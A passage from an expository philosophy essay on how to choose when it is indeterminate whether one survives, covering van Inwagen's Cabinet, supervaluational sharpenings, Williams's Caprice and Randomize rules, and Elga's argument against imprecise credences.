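# Choosing over time when it is indeterminate whether one survives

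## Indeterminate survival and the broker's offer

Philosophers of personal identity ask what makes a person at one time the same person as someone at a later time. Decision theorists ask how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Both questions matter when someone gives something up now for the sake of their own future, since on selfish grounds this makes sense only if the person who benefits later is the person who made the sacrifice. Usually they are clearly the same person, but in cases of indeterminate survival there is no settled fact about whether they are. This differs from there being a fact that nobody knows, and the usual method for choosing under ignorance may not apply.

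In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), J. Robert G. Williams developed a theory of how to choose in such cases. Roughly, it permits an agent to act on either answer to the question of whether it survives. But if the agent has to choose more than once, a series of choices that are each permitted can leave it worse off, whichever answer one adopts.

### The Cabinet

Williams's example comes from Peter van Inwagen's book *Material Beings* (1990). A person's life continues if someone sticks a pin in their finger, but it ends if a bomb blows them to bits, even if God puts the bits back together at once. There is a range of increasingly drastic disruptions between these two cases, and van Inwagen thinks it reasonable to suppose that for some of them it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the life ended. He calls these "indeterminate adventures". He holds that a person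 survives exactly when their life persists, and he expected hardly anyone to agree. But he thought that anyone who takes people to be complex material organisms would find it hard to deny that such adventures are possible.

He imagines a machine called the Cabinet. A person named Alpha goes in, and a person comes out whom the onlookers immediately name Omega. The dials are set to give the occupant an indeterminate adventure, and each philosopher may fill in what that setting does. Someone who thinks survival consists in psychological links might suppose that the Cabinet erases some of Alpha's early memories and some of his plans, so that it is unsettled whether enough remains. There is definitely a person before and a person after, but it is unsettled whether they are the same person.

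In 1978 Gareth Evans gave a short argument that identity cannot be indeterminate, which can be applied to the Cabinet. Suppose it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega. Then Alpha has the property of being indeterminately identical with Omega. Omega lacks that property, since it is determinate that Omega is Omega. So Alpha has a property that Omega lacks, which means they are two people and it was not indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega.

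In *Indeterminacy and Vagueness*, van Inwagen (2009) replies by rejecting the step about what Omega lacks. If Alpha has some property and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha, then it cannot be determinately true that Omega lacks that property. He also holds that both names definitely refer, one to whoever went in and the other to whoever came out, and concludes that the indeterminacy is in the world, not the language. David Lewis instead says that the names do not refer determinately, in which case Evans's argument fails. Although the choice between these replies matters a good deal for metaphysics, it matters little here because Williams builds his theory of choice to work with either.

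### Sharpenings

Williams describes indeterminacy using a technique called supervaluation. In a row of colour patches that runs by tiny steps from red to orange, for example, some patches are clearly red, some clearly are not, and many in the middle are borderline. One could draw a line anywhere among the borderline patches and call everything on the redder side red. A sharpening is one admissible way of settling every borderline case. To be admissible, it must get the clear cases right and never call one patch red while denying that a redder one is.

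A claim is determinately true if it is true on all sharpenings, determinately false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. An epistemicist, who takes vagueness to be a kind of ignorance, would say that exactly one sharpening is correct but we cannot find out which. On the supervaluational picture, the facts do not determine a single correct sharpening.

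This approach preserves most of classical logic. "The patch is red or it is not red" is true wherever one draws the line, so it is determinately true even of a patch in the middle. Likewise, it is determinate that Alpha either survives as Omega or does not. It is indeterminate which, because Alpha is Omega on survival sharpenings but not on non-survival sharpenings. But there is no third outcome, such as half-surviving, for Alpha to value.

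If there are finitely many sharpenings, we can also define the degree to which a claim is determinate as the proportion of sharpenings on which it is true. With infinitely many, we need a measure over them instead of a count. A patch right in the middle might be red on half of the sharpenings. Lewis's account supplies a natural version for survival. Each sharpening sets a minimum strength of psychological connection that two stages of a life must have to belong to one person, and the proportion of sharpenings on which Alpha is Omega is the proportion of these minimums that the actual connection exceeds.

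These shares obey the same arithmetic as probabilities. For instance, the share for a claim and the share for its negation add up to one. But the resemblance is so far only formal, and a share of 0.7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance of survival. If one ran the Cabinet a hundred times at the same setting, the same thing would happen every time, and each time it would be indeterminate whether Alpha had survived, whereas with a 70 per cent chance Alpha would survive about seventy of the runs and die in the rest.

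### The broker's table

Alpha is about to enter the Cabinet and knows it. He is entirely selfish, but he will give up something now if it brings him enough later. A broker offers him a contract. If Alpha pays 100 dollars now, Omega will receive 10,000 dollars afterwards. If he keeps the money, he can spend it on a party before he goes in.

Williams measures how good each outcome is for Alpha in utils. Alpha's life up to the Cabinet contributes −100. The years after it, if he has them, add 100. Riches add another 100, and the party adds 10. If he invests and survives, his total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If he invests and does not survive, his total is −100, since somebody else has the riches. If he rejects the offer and survives, his total is −100 + 100 + 10 = 10. If he rejects it and does not survive, his total is −100 + 10 = −90.

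| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

For comparison, Williams imagines a second machine, the chancy Cabinet. Each occupant has a 50 per cent chance of passing through unscathed. Otherwise, the machine destroys the occupant and assembles a person who is determinately someone else. Here Alpha can use the textbook method of multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results. The expected utility of investing is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and that of rejecting is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so he should invest. More generally, if the chance of survival is *p*, investing beats rejecting by 100*p* − 10, so it is the better choice at any chance above one in ten.

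In the original Cabinet, the four entries can stay the same. One might object that Alpha, even if he survives, comes out badly altered and should value the extra years less. Williams grants this but removes the problem by stipulation, supposing, for example, that the Cabinet erases traumatic memories along with the welcome ones. But Alpha no longer has a probability to put at the head of each column. In the chancy Cabinet, the 50 per cent measured his uncertainty about which of two things would happen. Here he may know exactly what will happen, down to the position of every particle, so neither further information nor waiting to see would help him. There is still no settled answer to whether he will be around to enjoy the money.

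The broker's offer adapts a case from Bernard Williams's *The Self and the Future* (1970), in which two people about to go through something like an exchange of bodies must decide, on selfish grounds, which of the resulting people gets 100,000 dollars and which gets tortured. Williams described how strange indeterminate survival is from the inside. Suppose I know that one of five people is going to be hurt, and that I am one of the five. I fear that it will turn out to be me and hope that it won't. But if it is a borderline case whether the person who gets hurt will be me, it will not turn out either way. Williams wrote that such a prospect has "no comprehensible representation in my expectations". He finished the paper unsure which option would be wise.

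Alpha could use the share of sharpenings on which he is Omega as his weight, but he would need a reason beyond the sharpenings themselves. In a second paper, *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, Williams (2014) distinguishes four theories that all use sharpenings but differ over what to believe about an indeterminate claim. If a claim is true only when it is true on every sharpening, Alpha should have no confidence that he is Omega and none that he is not. If a claim is true whenever it is not false on every sharpening, he should be fully confident of both. If exactly one sharpening is correct but it is indeterminate which, it is also indeterminate whether his confidence should be 1 or 0. If truth comes in degrees, his confidence should equal the share, so this is the only one of the four theories that justifies using the share as his weight.

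### Four patterns of response

In any single case Alpha either invests or rejects, so one choice shows little about his policy. To bring the policy out, Williams imagines running the case many times, with duplicates of Alpha or with an Alpha whose memory the makers of the Cabinet wipe between runs, and varying the size of Omega's prize. Four patterns stand out. Alpha might always accept, however large or small the prize. He might always reject. He might have a threshold, so that he invariably rejects when the prize is below a certain size and invariably accepts when it is above. Or he might be inconstant, and sometimes invest and sometimes reject with the very same prize on offer. (Taken literally, the first pattern has him give up the party for a prize worth less than the party, which is foolish even if he survives. It is fairer to consider only prizes worth having.)

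Williams favours inconstancy and sketches an argument for it by elimination. He starts from the premise that identity is what matters in survival, which he spells out as a biconditional: Alpha's self-interested choices should be sensitive to how a later person fares if and only if that later person is Alpha. Suppose the right policy is always to reject. Then Omega's welfare should make no difference to Alpha's choices, so by the biconditional Omega is not Alpha. Suppose instead that the right policy is always to accept. Then Omega's welfare should always make a difference, so Omega is Alpha. Either policy therefore implies an answer to whether Omega is Alpha. If the premises are determinately true, so is that answer, which contradicts the stipulation that there is no determinate answer.

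This argument counts against the claim that Alpha *ought* always to reject, or always to accept. It doesn't count against an Alpha who always rejects without thinking that he has to, since each rejection is the best choice on the non-survival sharpenings. The argument also seems not to count against inconstancy, for a similar reason. On any one occasion, an inconstant Alpha treats Omega's welfare either as fully his own or as no concern of his. Each attitude is correct on some sharpenings, and the overall pattern implies neither that he survives nor that he doesn't.

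The threshold view is harder to argue against, partly because it looks sensible. An Alpha with a threshold gives Omega's welfare some weight, though less than he would give to his own. Derek Parfit provided a rationale for this. He held that what matters in survival is how strongly the later person is psychologically connected to the earlier one, and that concern should shrink in proportion as that connection weakens. In Williams's worked version, Alpha is connected to Omega to degree 0.7, so everything that happens after the Cabinet counts for 0.7 of its full value. Investing is then worth −100 + 0.7 × 200, or +40, and rejecting is worth −90 + 0.7 × 100, or −20, so Alpha should invest. With these figures, he should invest whenever the riches are worth more than about 14 utils, because 0.7 times that amount just makes up for the lost party.

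A chancy Cabinet with a 70 per cent chance of survival would also give +40 and −20, and this is where Williams finds the drawback of the view. Suppose Alpha wants to keep Parfit's numbers but cares about identity. Investing is worth −100 + 200 to him if he is Omega, and −100 if he is not. The average of the two, weighted by his confidence *c* that he is Omega, is −100 + 200*c*, which equals Parfit's +40 only if *c* is 0.7. On Lewis's account, the degree of connection is also the share of sharpenings on which Alpha is Omega. So Alpha's confidence has to match that share, and of the four theories, only the one with degrees of truth requires this.

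The elimination then works only for someone who rejects both epistemicism and degrees of truth but still holds that identity is what matters. That person has only inconstancy left. An epistemicist can keep the threshold, because on that view Alpha is merely ignorant and can assign a probability to surviving. A believer in degrees of truth can keep it as well. Williams claims no more than this. He says explicitly that the paper's purpose is to build a model on which inconstancy would be rational, not to prove that it is the right response. *Decision making under indeterminacy* (Williams 2013), a draft from the year before, was bolder. It argued directly for inconstancy from two numbered theses, that identity is what matters and that indeterminacy gives no reason to revise classical logic and semantics. The published version is safer to rely on. Williams also thinks that indeterminacy calls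 for different attitudes in different domains, so even a successful argument about survival would not settle how to act on other kinds of borderline cases.

A follower of Parfit would reject the argument's first premise. Parfit held both that identity can be indeterminate and that it is not what matters, and the lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* support the second claim with a case of division. Surgeons transplant each half of my brain into a different body, and both transplants succeed. If only one had succeeded, I would have survived. I cannot be identical with both of the resulting people, because they are two and I am one, and nothing favours either over the other. But my relation to each is as good as it would have been if the other half had perished, and it would be odd for a double success to amount to death. So Parfit concluded that I have reason to care about the psychological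 relation, with or without identity. Asking which of the two is me is like asking which of two new parties is the old one after a political party splits, because we can stipulate an answer but there is none to discover.

On this view, Alpha doesn't need a two-column table. He needs to know how strongly Omega is connected to him, which is a matter of degree and involves no indeterminacy that bears on his choice. Williams can reply that, by stipulation, Alpha wants good things to happen to himself, not to whoever is suitably connected to him. A Parfitian may think this desire is confused, but we can still ask what an agent who has it should do.

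### Imprecise credence, dominance and choices in sequence

An agent who invests on Monday and turns down the identical contract on Tuesday seems to be dithering. Williams borrows the notion of imprecise credence to explain how the agent's choices could be rational. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the standard picture represents all of an agent's credences with a single probability function. An imprecise credence is a state of belief represented by a set of probability functions. Its advocates, including Isaac Levi, had ordinary uncertainty in mind. One can be exactly half confident that a fair coin will land heads, but one's evidence may not support any particular degree of confidence about the state of the economy some years from now.

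Williams obtains the set from the sharpenings. Alpha is certain that he will enter the Cabinet and that Omega will come out, so his credence that he survives is 1 on a survival sharpening and 0 on a non-survival sharpening. If he were only half confident of entering, because it might all be a bad dream, these credences would be 1 and 0.5. Each sharpening also determines whether money for Omega is money for him, and therefore what he wants. The full description of his mind is thus a set of pairs, each with one probability function and one utility function. If Alpha is sure of entering, no member of the set gives survival a credence of 0.6. Levi and many others would add all the averages in between, but Williams leaves them out because no sharpening corresponds to them in this setting.

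A dominance principle is the minimal link between such a state and action. It forbids any act that is best on no member of the set. Suppose Alpha could also throw his 100 dollars into a river. He would then have no party and no riches, which is worth 0 if he survives and −100 if he does not. Investing is the best act if he survives and rejecting is the best if he does not, so the principle forbids throwing the money away. Because it only forbids acts, it leaves open whether Alpha may freely choose between investing and rejecting. Caprice, a rule that Williams takes from the philosopher Brian Weatherson, permits him to do so, and Williams's own rule, Randomize, adds chances.

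The discussion so far concerns a single choice. In a sequential choice, the agent acts at several points, each time knowing what it did before, and the outcome depends on the whole path. Decision theorists draw such problems as trees, with a fork for every choice. If the broker comes back an hour later with a second contract, we can ask whether Alpha's second answer is permissible given his current situation, or whether his two answers together form a permissible course of action. With a single sharpening and settled preferences, these two questions usually have the same answer. With several sharpenings, the answers can differ, because Alpha's first choice may be best only if he survives and his second only if he does not.

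## Rules for a single choice: Caprice, Randomize and the ban on compromise

A decision rule has to determine which acts are permissible for Alpha when the pairs of beliefs and desires that make up his state of mind conflict with each other. Both of Williams's rules use these pairs directly, so it matters how Williams constructs them.

### One pair for each sharpening

Williams starts with Alpha's beliefs about everything that isn't borderline. He represents them as a credence *c*(*w*) in each possible world *w*, where a world fixes the position of every particle but leaves open who is who and what counts as red. Once we add a sharpening *s*, every claim *q* is either true or false at every world. Write *t*ₛ(*q*, *w*) for 1 if *q* is true at *w* on that sharpening, and for 0 if it is false. Alpha's credence in *q* on that sharpening is then the total credence he gives to the worlds where *q*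 is true:

*P*ₛ(*q*) = Σ *c*(*w*) × *t*ₛ(*q*, *w*)

Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, illustrates the formula with a colour patch in a bag. You are half confident that its shade is a clear red and half confident that it is a particular borderline shade. On a sharpening that counts the borderline shade as red, your credence that the patch is red should be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. On a sharpening that doesn't, it should be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Treating the borderline case as fifty-fifty would give 0.75, but no sharpening yields that number, and Williams calls it "definitely wrong".

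Desires work the same way. A sharpening settles whether Alpha gets the long life, the riches and the party in a given world, and adding up the values of the ones Alpha gets gives that world's utility on that sharpening. With a credence and a utility for each world, we can calculate the expected utility of every act, so each sharpening has its own ranking of Alpha's options.

The pairs can agree even when you know that a claim is indeterminate. Suppose it is indeterminate whether the word "hails" means heads or tails, and someone is about to toss a fair coin. Your credence that the coin will land hails should be 0.5 on either meaning, so a bet on hails is worth the same on both sharpenings and you can evaluate it as usual. The indeterminacy of Alpha's survival makes the broker's offer difficult only because the sharpenings disagree about which act is best.

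### Caprice

Caprice is the rule that an isolated act is permissible if and only if it is best on at least one sharpening. The "only if" half is the dominance principle. The "if" half permits such an act however badly it does on the other sharpenings. Brian Weatherson proposed a rule of this kind for imprecise credences in *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*, after arguing that all earlier attempts to extend decision theory to such cases were incoherent. His version assesses whole sequences of acts, whereas Williams first applies the rule to single acts.

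Applied to the broker's offer, Caprice permits both answers, since investing is best if Alpha survives and rejecting is best if he doesn't.

"Permissible" has a weak sense here. Williams, in the 2011 manuscript, accepts the ordinary principle that one is required to do whatever has the highest expected utility. For Alpha, this means that one of the two acts is required and the other is wrong, but it is indeterminate which is which. Alpha still has a kind of immunity from criticism if he invests. Anyone who told him he was wrong to invest would be siding with the non-survival sharpenings, and a critic who takes no side on indeterminate questions has no basis for the complaint. Williams calls such acts "weakly permissible" and compares the difference between weak and ordinary permissibility to that between decriminalising something and legalising it.

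This immunity is a fairly weak recommendation, and Bales (2017) argues that it is sometimes not enough. He uses the Cabinet to construct a case in which every option is suboptimal on at least one sharpening, and one option is permissible on some sharpening but still not worth choosing. This can happen when options tie. Suppose Alpha can reject the offer in two ways. Both leave him the money for his party, but one also gives Omega 500 dollars at no cost to Alpha. If Alpha doesn't survive, the two are equally good and both beat investing. If he does survive, the one with the gift is better, though investing is better still. Caprice permits him to choose the option without the gift, because it ties for best on the sharpenings where he doesn't survive. But he has no reason to choose it, since the option with the gift is at least as good on every sharpening and better on some.

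Williams's remarks on ties don't solve the problem. He suggests that when several acts are tied on the sharpening one acts on, one has the same options as in an ordinary tie, and perhaps any of them will do. The obvious repair is to forbid an act whenever another is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one. This doesn't change the verdict on the original offer. Bales proposes two alternatives to the principles he rejects, so he concludes that we need a better principle, not that indeterminacy leaves us without guidance.

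### Randomize

Caprice permits Alpha to invest on one occasion and reject the identical offer on another, but it doesn't imply that he will. An Alpha who always acts on the survival sharpenings does nothing impermissible, and neither does one who acts on them only when the prize is above a certain size, although this is the threshold pattern. He could also be a pessimist and always choose the act whose worst result is less bad. Here he would reject, since −90 is better than −100. An optimist who compares the best results would always invest.

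Levi defended a rule for imprecise credences that resembles the pessimist's. One first rules out the acts that are not best on any credence function in the set, and then picks the remaining act with the best worst case. Williams is tempted to treat such second steps as standards for criticising acts that are already permissible, so that investing might be permissible but reckless. But such standards would not make anyone inconstant, and inconstancy is the pattern he wants to explain.

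So he adds Randomize, which requires Alpha to choose at random, with the chance of each act equal to the share of sharpenings that favour it. If investing is best on 30 per cent of the sharpenings, Alpha should have a 30 per cent chance of investing. If there are infinitely many sharpenings, the chances come from the same measure that defines degrees of determinacy. On Lewis's account of survival, a degree of connection of 0.7 between Alpha and Omega would give a 70 per cent chance of investing.

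The rule needs each sharpening to pick out a single act, or a set of tied acts. A sharpening can fail to do this when Alpha is also uncertain, in the ordinary imprecise way, about something that the sharpenings don't settle. Williams suggests first handling that uncertainty within each sharpening, using whatever rule one favours for it, and treating the result as what that sharpening picks out. Alpha has no such uncertainty about the broker's offer.

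Under Randomize, the size of the prize doesn't affect how often Alpha invests, as long as the prize is worth more to him than the party. If the share of survival sharpenings is 1 per cent, he invests one time in a hundred, whether the prize is worth 20 utils or a million. In a chancy Cabinet with a 1 per cent chance of survival, by contrast, he should invest every time if the prize is worth more than 1,000 utils, and never if it is worth less. The difference arises because Randomize uses the share only to decide how often Alpha acts on each answer, whereas the main use of a probability in decision theory is to multiply it by what is at stake.

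Williams's evidence for Randomize comes partly from how people talk about borderline cases. Saying something can be treated as an act worth +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. If a patch is red on 80 per cent of sharpenings, someone following Randomize has an 80 per cent chance of affirming that it is red, and the chance falls as the patches get more orange. This seems about right. Randomize also fits the sorites paradox, which starts from the thought that no red patch is followed by one that isn't red. If there are a hundred places to draw the line, only one of them falls between a given pair of neighbours, so someone following Randomize has a 99 per cent chance of denying that the line falls there. But nobody following the rule would accept that the line falls between no pair at all, because that is false on every sharpening.

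An epistemicist would predict more caution. On that view, one should be very confident that the line isn't between this particular pair, but shouldn't flatly deny that it is, since for all one knows it is there. Williams thinks people do flatly deny it, and he counts this in favour of his model.

I think this is decent evidence about how people behave, but it doesn't show that anyone *ought* to choose with these chances. If Alpha always acts on the survival sharpenings, no neutral critic can fault any of his choices, and I find it hard to see what further mistake he makes by not having the right odds beforehand. Caprice follows from fairly modest assumptions about what a neutral critic can say, whereas the main reason for adding Randomize is that it yields the inconstancy Williams set out to model.

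### Choosing at random and flipping a coin

Under Randomize, choosing at random means choosing to invest or to reject without having had a settled disposition towards either. Williams insists that this is different from flipping a coin. Someone who decides to flip a coin has chosen a third option, letting the coin decide. They have not chosen to invest, even if the coin lands heads and they end up with the contract.

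In his example, you like two cupcakes equally but may eat only one. People will sensibly tell you to just pick one, and it would be odd to take this as advice to add a coin flip to your options and then choose it. Eating the first cupcake, eating the second and flipping a coin between them all have the same expected utility, so adding the flip turns a two-way tie into a three-way tie. (This assumes that nothing else depends on the flip. Williams mentions a possible exception, a madman who shoots people for using coins.) If it is all right to settle the three-way tie by just picking the coin flip, it was already all right to just pick a cupcake.

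Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, makes the same point about standard decision theory, where a coin flip can be as good as the acts it chooses between only if they are equally good. He defines a mixed strategy as one that leaves an agent less certain of its own act than it could have been. This definition helps with Williams's distinction. Zollman's character Julie doesn't know what she will order for lunch tomorrow, but only because she hasn't decided yet, so she has not adopted a mixed strategy. An Alpha who is about to choose at random is in a similar position. His uncertainty ends when he chooses, and what he chooses is an ordinary act.

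The distinction hardly matters for cupcakes, since all the options are equally good. It matters for Alpha because investing and rejecting are not equally good on any sharpening. Caprice forbids him to flip a coin between them, because flipping is worse than investing if he survives and worse than rejecting if he doesn't. Randomize, however, requires him to choose between the same two acts at random. With a fair coin and an even split of sharpenings, both procedures give the outcomes the same chances, so it is surprising that one is required and the other forbidden. Williams calls the result "both intriguing and puzzling".

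He could defend the result by pointing out that following a rule that recommends flipping a coin, as some rules for imprecise credences do, can lead to regret. Zollman describes a traveller who knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20 and 70 per cent, and who wants the option with the highest worst-case expected utility. Depending on how much she dislikes long layovers, flipping a coin between a fast flight and a safe one can be strictly better than booking either. She asks a friend to flip the coin, and the friend reports that it is the fast flight. By her own standard she is now worse off than before she heard the news, and she wishes she had booked the safe one. Alpha avoids this kind of regret because his act is best on a sharpening and he never preferred a gamble between the two acts to both of them.

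### The ban on compromise

The same reasoning that rules out flipping a coin also rules out every other hedge. Williams's example is a patient on the border between life and death. A doctor can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. Money spent on this patient can't be spent on others. Williams gives no figures, so suppose the expensive treatment does 100 units of good to a living patient and costs 30, while the cheap one does 70 and costs 5.

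| | Patient is alive | Patient is dead |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive treatment | 70 | −30 |
| Cheap treatment | 65 | −5 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 |

If the doctor doesn't know whether the patient is alive, and thinks the chances are even, the expected values are 20, 30 and 0. The cheap treatment is best, and it remains best for any chance of life between about 7 and 83 per cent. But suppose the doctor knows everything about the patient's condition, and it is indeterminate whether someone in that condition is alive. Then the expensive treatment is best on the sharpenings where the patient is alive, and no treatment is best on the others. The cheap treatment is best on none, so Caprice forbids it, and the doctor must either give the expensive treatment or not treat the patient.

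At first this looks like a reason to reject the rule. Whether the patient is alive or dead, the cheap treatment is nearly as good as the best option for that case, while each of the permitted acts risks a much bigger mistake. The doctor could naturally say that she wanted to avoid getting it badly wrong.

I think the best reply is that hedging makes sense under ignorance because there is something to hedge against. If half of a hundred patients are alive and we can't tell which, giving everyone the cheap treatment does 3,000 units of good overall, compared with 2,000 for the expensive one. The good results and the wasted money average out. But if a hundred patients are all in the same borderline condition, they are all alive or all dead on any given sharpening. If they are alive, giving them all the expensive treatment does 7,000 units of good, compared with 6,500 for the cheap one. If they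 are dead, it is best to treat none of them. So the cheap treatment isn't the best policy for everyone on any sharpening. This supports the ban if the hospital has to adopt one policy for all of them. It doesn't support the ban for a doctor who chooses afresh at each bed, since she might treat some patients and not others, and then we have to evaluate her choices together.

*Classicism and Indeterminacy* explains the difference using a principle called negative dominance. The principle is that if you ought not to do something given each possible answer to a question, then you ought not to do it at all. Williams thinks this is correct for indeterminacy but wrong for ignorance. His counterexample for ignorance is a puzzle in which ten miners are in one of two shafts, you don't know which, and a flood is coming. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and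 if you do nothing, one drowns. Wherever the miners are, doing nothing is not the best act, but it is clearly what you should do unless you are more than 90 per cent sure of their location.

Levi could accept this verdict about the miners because he adds the averages to the set. If the set contains 0 and 1, it also contains 0.5, and doing nothing is best on that function. Williams says explicitly that leaving the averages out makes negative dominance acceptable for indeterminacy. So the ban on compromise comes from combining Caprice with a set that lacks the averages. If we added them, Caprice would permit the cheap treatment.

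The ban therefore doesn't always rule out moderate acts. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) discusses someone with a bag of goods to give to either a homeless charity or an arts charity, where it is indeterminate how much artistic activity is worth a night's shelter. Suppose this person could also split the bag, and each charity has less use for the second half than for the first. Splitting is then best at a middling rate of exchange between the two values. That rate is admissible, so it corresponds to a sharpening, and Caprice permits the split. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams argues that choices between conflicting values are in general choices under indeterminacy, and that his theory explains their characteristic features. Survival is a harsher case because it has only two answers, with no sharpening between them.

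### The hamster and the marbles

The philosopher Sarah Moss thinks that Caprice rules out too much, and she gives two counterexamples. One involves a hamster and a lethal exit door, with either fifty cents or fifty dollars at stake. A simpler case shows why the sums might matter. An act brings in some money, but it ends a life on some sharpenings and harms nobody on the others. Fifty dollars may be no more adequate than fifty cents on the sharpenings where a life is at stake, and fifty cents is already reason enough on the others, so the two sums give the same ranking on every sharpening. But someone might well decline the act for fifty cents and do it for fifty dollars, because they think only the larger sum is worth it when it is indeterminate whether a life is at stake.

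Caprice permits each of these choices on its own, because each is best on some sharpening. But it doesn't account for the reason behind them, which involves giving the life only part of its value. If we add a middle option like the cheap treatment, the same reason can lead to an act that Caprice forbids.

The other counterexample is Weatherson's. A marble is either red or black, and you have no idea how likely each is. You can have 45 cents for certain, a bet that pays a dollar if the marble is red, or a bet that pays a dollar if it is black. If your credence in red is *p*, the bet on red is worth *p* dollars and the bet on black is worth 1 − *p* dollars. Whatever *p* is, one of the bets is worth at least 50 cents, so taking the 45 cents is never best and Caprice forbids it. But taking the 45 cents seems reasonable.

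Filling the gaps in the set doesn't help here, because at every value of *p* between 0 and 1, at least one bet pays more on average than the certain 45 cents. A different attitude to risk would help. At *p* = 0.5, each bet is an even chance of a dollar or nothing, and many people would rather have the 45 cents. Caprice doesn't allow for this preference if we value the bets in money and compare only their averages.

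The marble case is weaker evidence against Williams than the hamster case. The marble has a definite colour that you don't know, and Williams already thinks that ignorance and indeterminacy call for different rules. So he can let you take the 45 cents and still hold that Alpha may not hedge. An advocate of Caprice for imprecise credences in general can't give this reply.

### Acting on weights in between

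Moss's revised rule also lets the agent act on an intermediate weight for survival, such as 0.3 or 0.7, rather than only on 0 or 1, and on different attitudes to risk. An act is permissible if it is best on some combination of weight and risk attitude. With the figures above, the doctor may give the cheap treatment, because it is best on any weight between about 0.07 and 0.83. A cautious agent may take the 45 cents. Alpha may turn down small prizes and accept large ones by sticking to a weight of 0.7, and he may give that weight as his reason.

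Williams would object that no sharpening yields the 0.7, and he says that adding the averages would be "utterly ad hoc". As with the patch in the bag, an intermediate credence is mistaken on every sharpening, so acting on it means acting on a view that is determinately wrong.

One answer is that acting on a weight is different from believing it. Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, develops Moss's suggestion that an agent with imprecise credences has to "identify" with a precise one when it makes a decision. He argues that identifying with a credence is fundamentally a matter of accepting a claim about probabilities, which is different from believing it. Lennertz is writing about imprecise credences, but we can try the idea on Alpha, who might accept a 0.7 probability of survival when dealing with the broker without believing it. This removes the charge that he has a mistaken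 belief. It doesn't explain why a claim that is false on every sharpening should be a good one to act on, and I expect Williams would press this.

The revised rule may also leave nothing distinctive about indeterminacy. It gives up the ban on compromise, which Williams presents as the most characteristic feature of his account. An Alpha who always uses a weight of 0.7 will behave like someone in a chancy Cabinet with a 70 per cent chance of survival, so we couldn't tell from his choices that he took his survival to be indeterminate.

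Indeterminacy still differs from known risk under the revised rule, because no fact fixes the weight. In the chancy Cabinet, the known chance fixes it, and someone who acted on 0.2 when the chance was 0.7 would be making a mistake. When the matter is indeterminate, Alpha may use 0.2, and two agents with the same evidence and desires may permissibly act on different weights. But an agent who has no idea how likely the red marble is, which is the deeper sort of ignorance Levi had in mind, has the same freedom. Someone who accepts the revised rule should probably conclude that indeterminacy and deep ignorance call for the same treatment in single choices.

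I don't find that conclusion absurd. The case for treating them differently depends on the thought that there is nothing to hedge against once all the facts are known, and that thought should not obviously outweigh the appeal of the cheap treatment. The later literature has not settled the matter. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams surveys several families of theory, including one that treats indeterminacy as a special case of ordinary uncertainty, and reports no consensus on how indeterminacy bears on rational choice. In *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences*, Bowen (2023) still describes it as unclear what attitude a rational agent should take to an indeterminate claim, or whether any norm prescribes one.

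However, the revised rule is more permissive than Caprice. Alpha may still act on a weight of 1 and invest, or on a weight of 0 and reject, but he may now also act on any weight in between. If Caprice causes him trouble by letting him act on one answer today and the other tomorrow, the revised rule does not prevent that.

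## Elga's argument against imprecise credences and its survival version

Philosophers who work on imprecise credence had run into this problem before Williams published his theory. Elga (2010) used it in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* to argue that a perfectly rational agent never has imprecise credences. His example is about ordinary uncertainty, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, but it can be turned into a case about survival with hardly any change. We can therefore ask whether the replies to Elga also help Alpha.

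### Two bets on the weather

Elga's opponents think that evidence can be too thin to support any exact degree of confidence. Suppose a stranger on the street starts pulling things out of a bag. The first three are a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No particular number seems right for your confidence that the next one will be toothpaste, and a faster brain wouldn't help, because the evidence itself is unspecific. Elga quotes James Joyce, who says that the proper response to such evidence is to refrain from assigning precise probabilities. On this view, your credence might span the whole range from 10 to 80 per cent.

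Elga replies that anyone who says this must explain what a person with such a credence may do. He tests the possible answers on two bets about a claim H, for instance that it will rain tomorrow.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B only | +15 | −10 |
| Both bets | +5 | +5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 |

You decide about Bet A and immediately afterwards about Bet B. You know in advance that you will be offered both. Between the two decisions, you get no new evidence about H and don't change your mind about it. You care only about money, and each extra dollar matters to you as much as the last.

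If you have a precise credence *p* in H, Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* to you and Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10. You take Bet A if *p* is below 60 per cent and Bet B if *p* is above 40 per cent. Every value of *p* meets at least one of these conditions, so you never refuse both bets. If your credence is imprecise and ranges from 10 to 80 per cent, each bet has positive value at some credences in that range and negative value at others.

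The argument then goes as follows:

1. If a perfectly rational agent can have imprecise credences, there is a good account of how they limit what it may do.
2. A perfectly rational agent in this situation takes at least one of the bets.
3. Permissive rules, such as Caprice applied to each bet separately, allow the agent to refuse both.
4. Strict rules, which turn an imprecise credence into exact betting odds, defeat the purpose of having one.
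5. The remaining rules let earlier choices limit later ones. They either make the agent change its opinion without new evidence or make different demands in situations that are alike in every way it cares about.

Elga can think of no other plausible kind of rule, so he concludes that there is no good account and that perfect rationality therefore requires precise credences.

Elga illustrates the fourth premise with the midpoint rule, which treats a credence of 10 to 80 per cent as if it were exactly 45 per cent. Under this rule, you should pay up to 45 dollars, but no more, for a ticket worth 100 dollars if the next object is toothpaste. But if it is strange for the evidence to require a credence of exactly 45 per cent, it is just as strange for it to require a price of exactly 45 dollars. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) adds that the midpoint rule is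 worse than he had thought. He had said that people who follow it bet as if they had precise credences, but Moss found a follower whose bets match those of no rational agent with precise credences.

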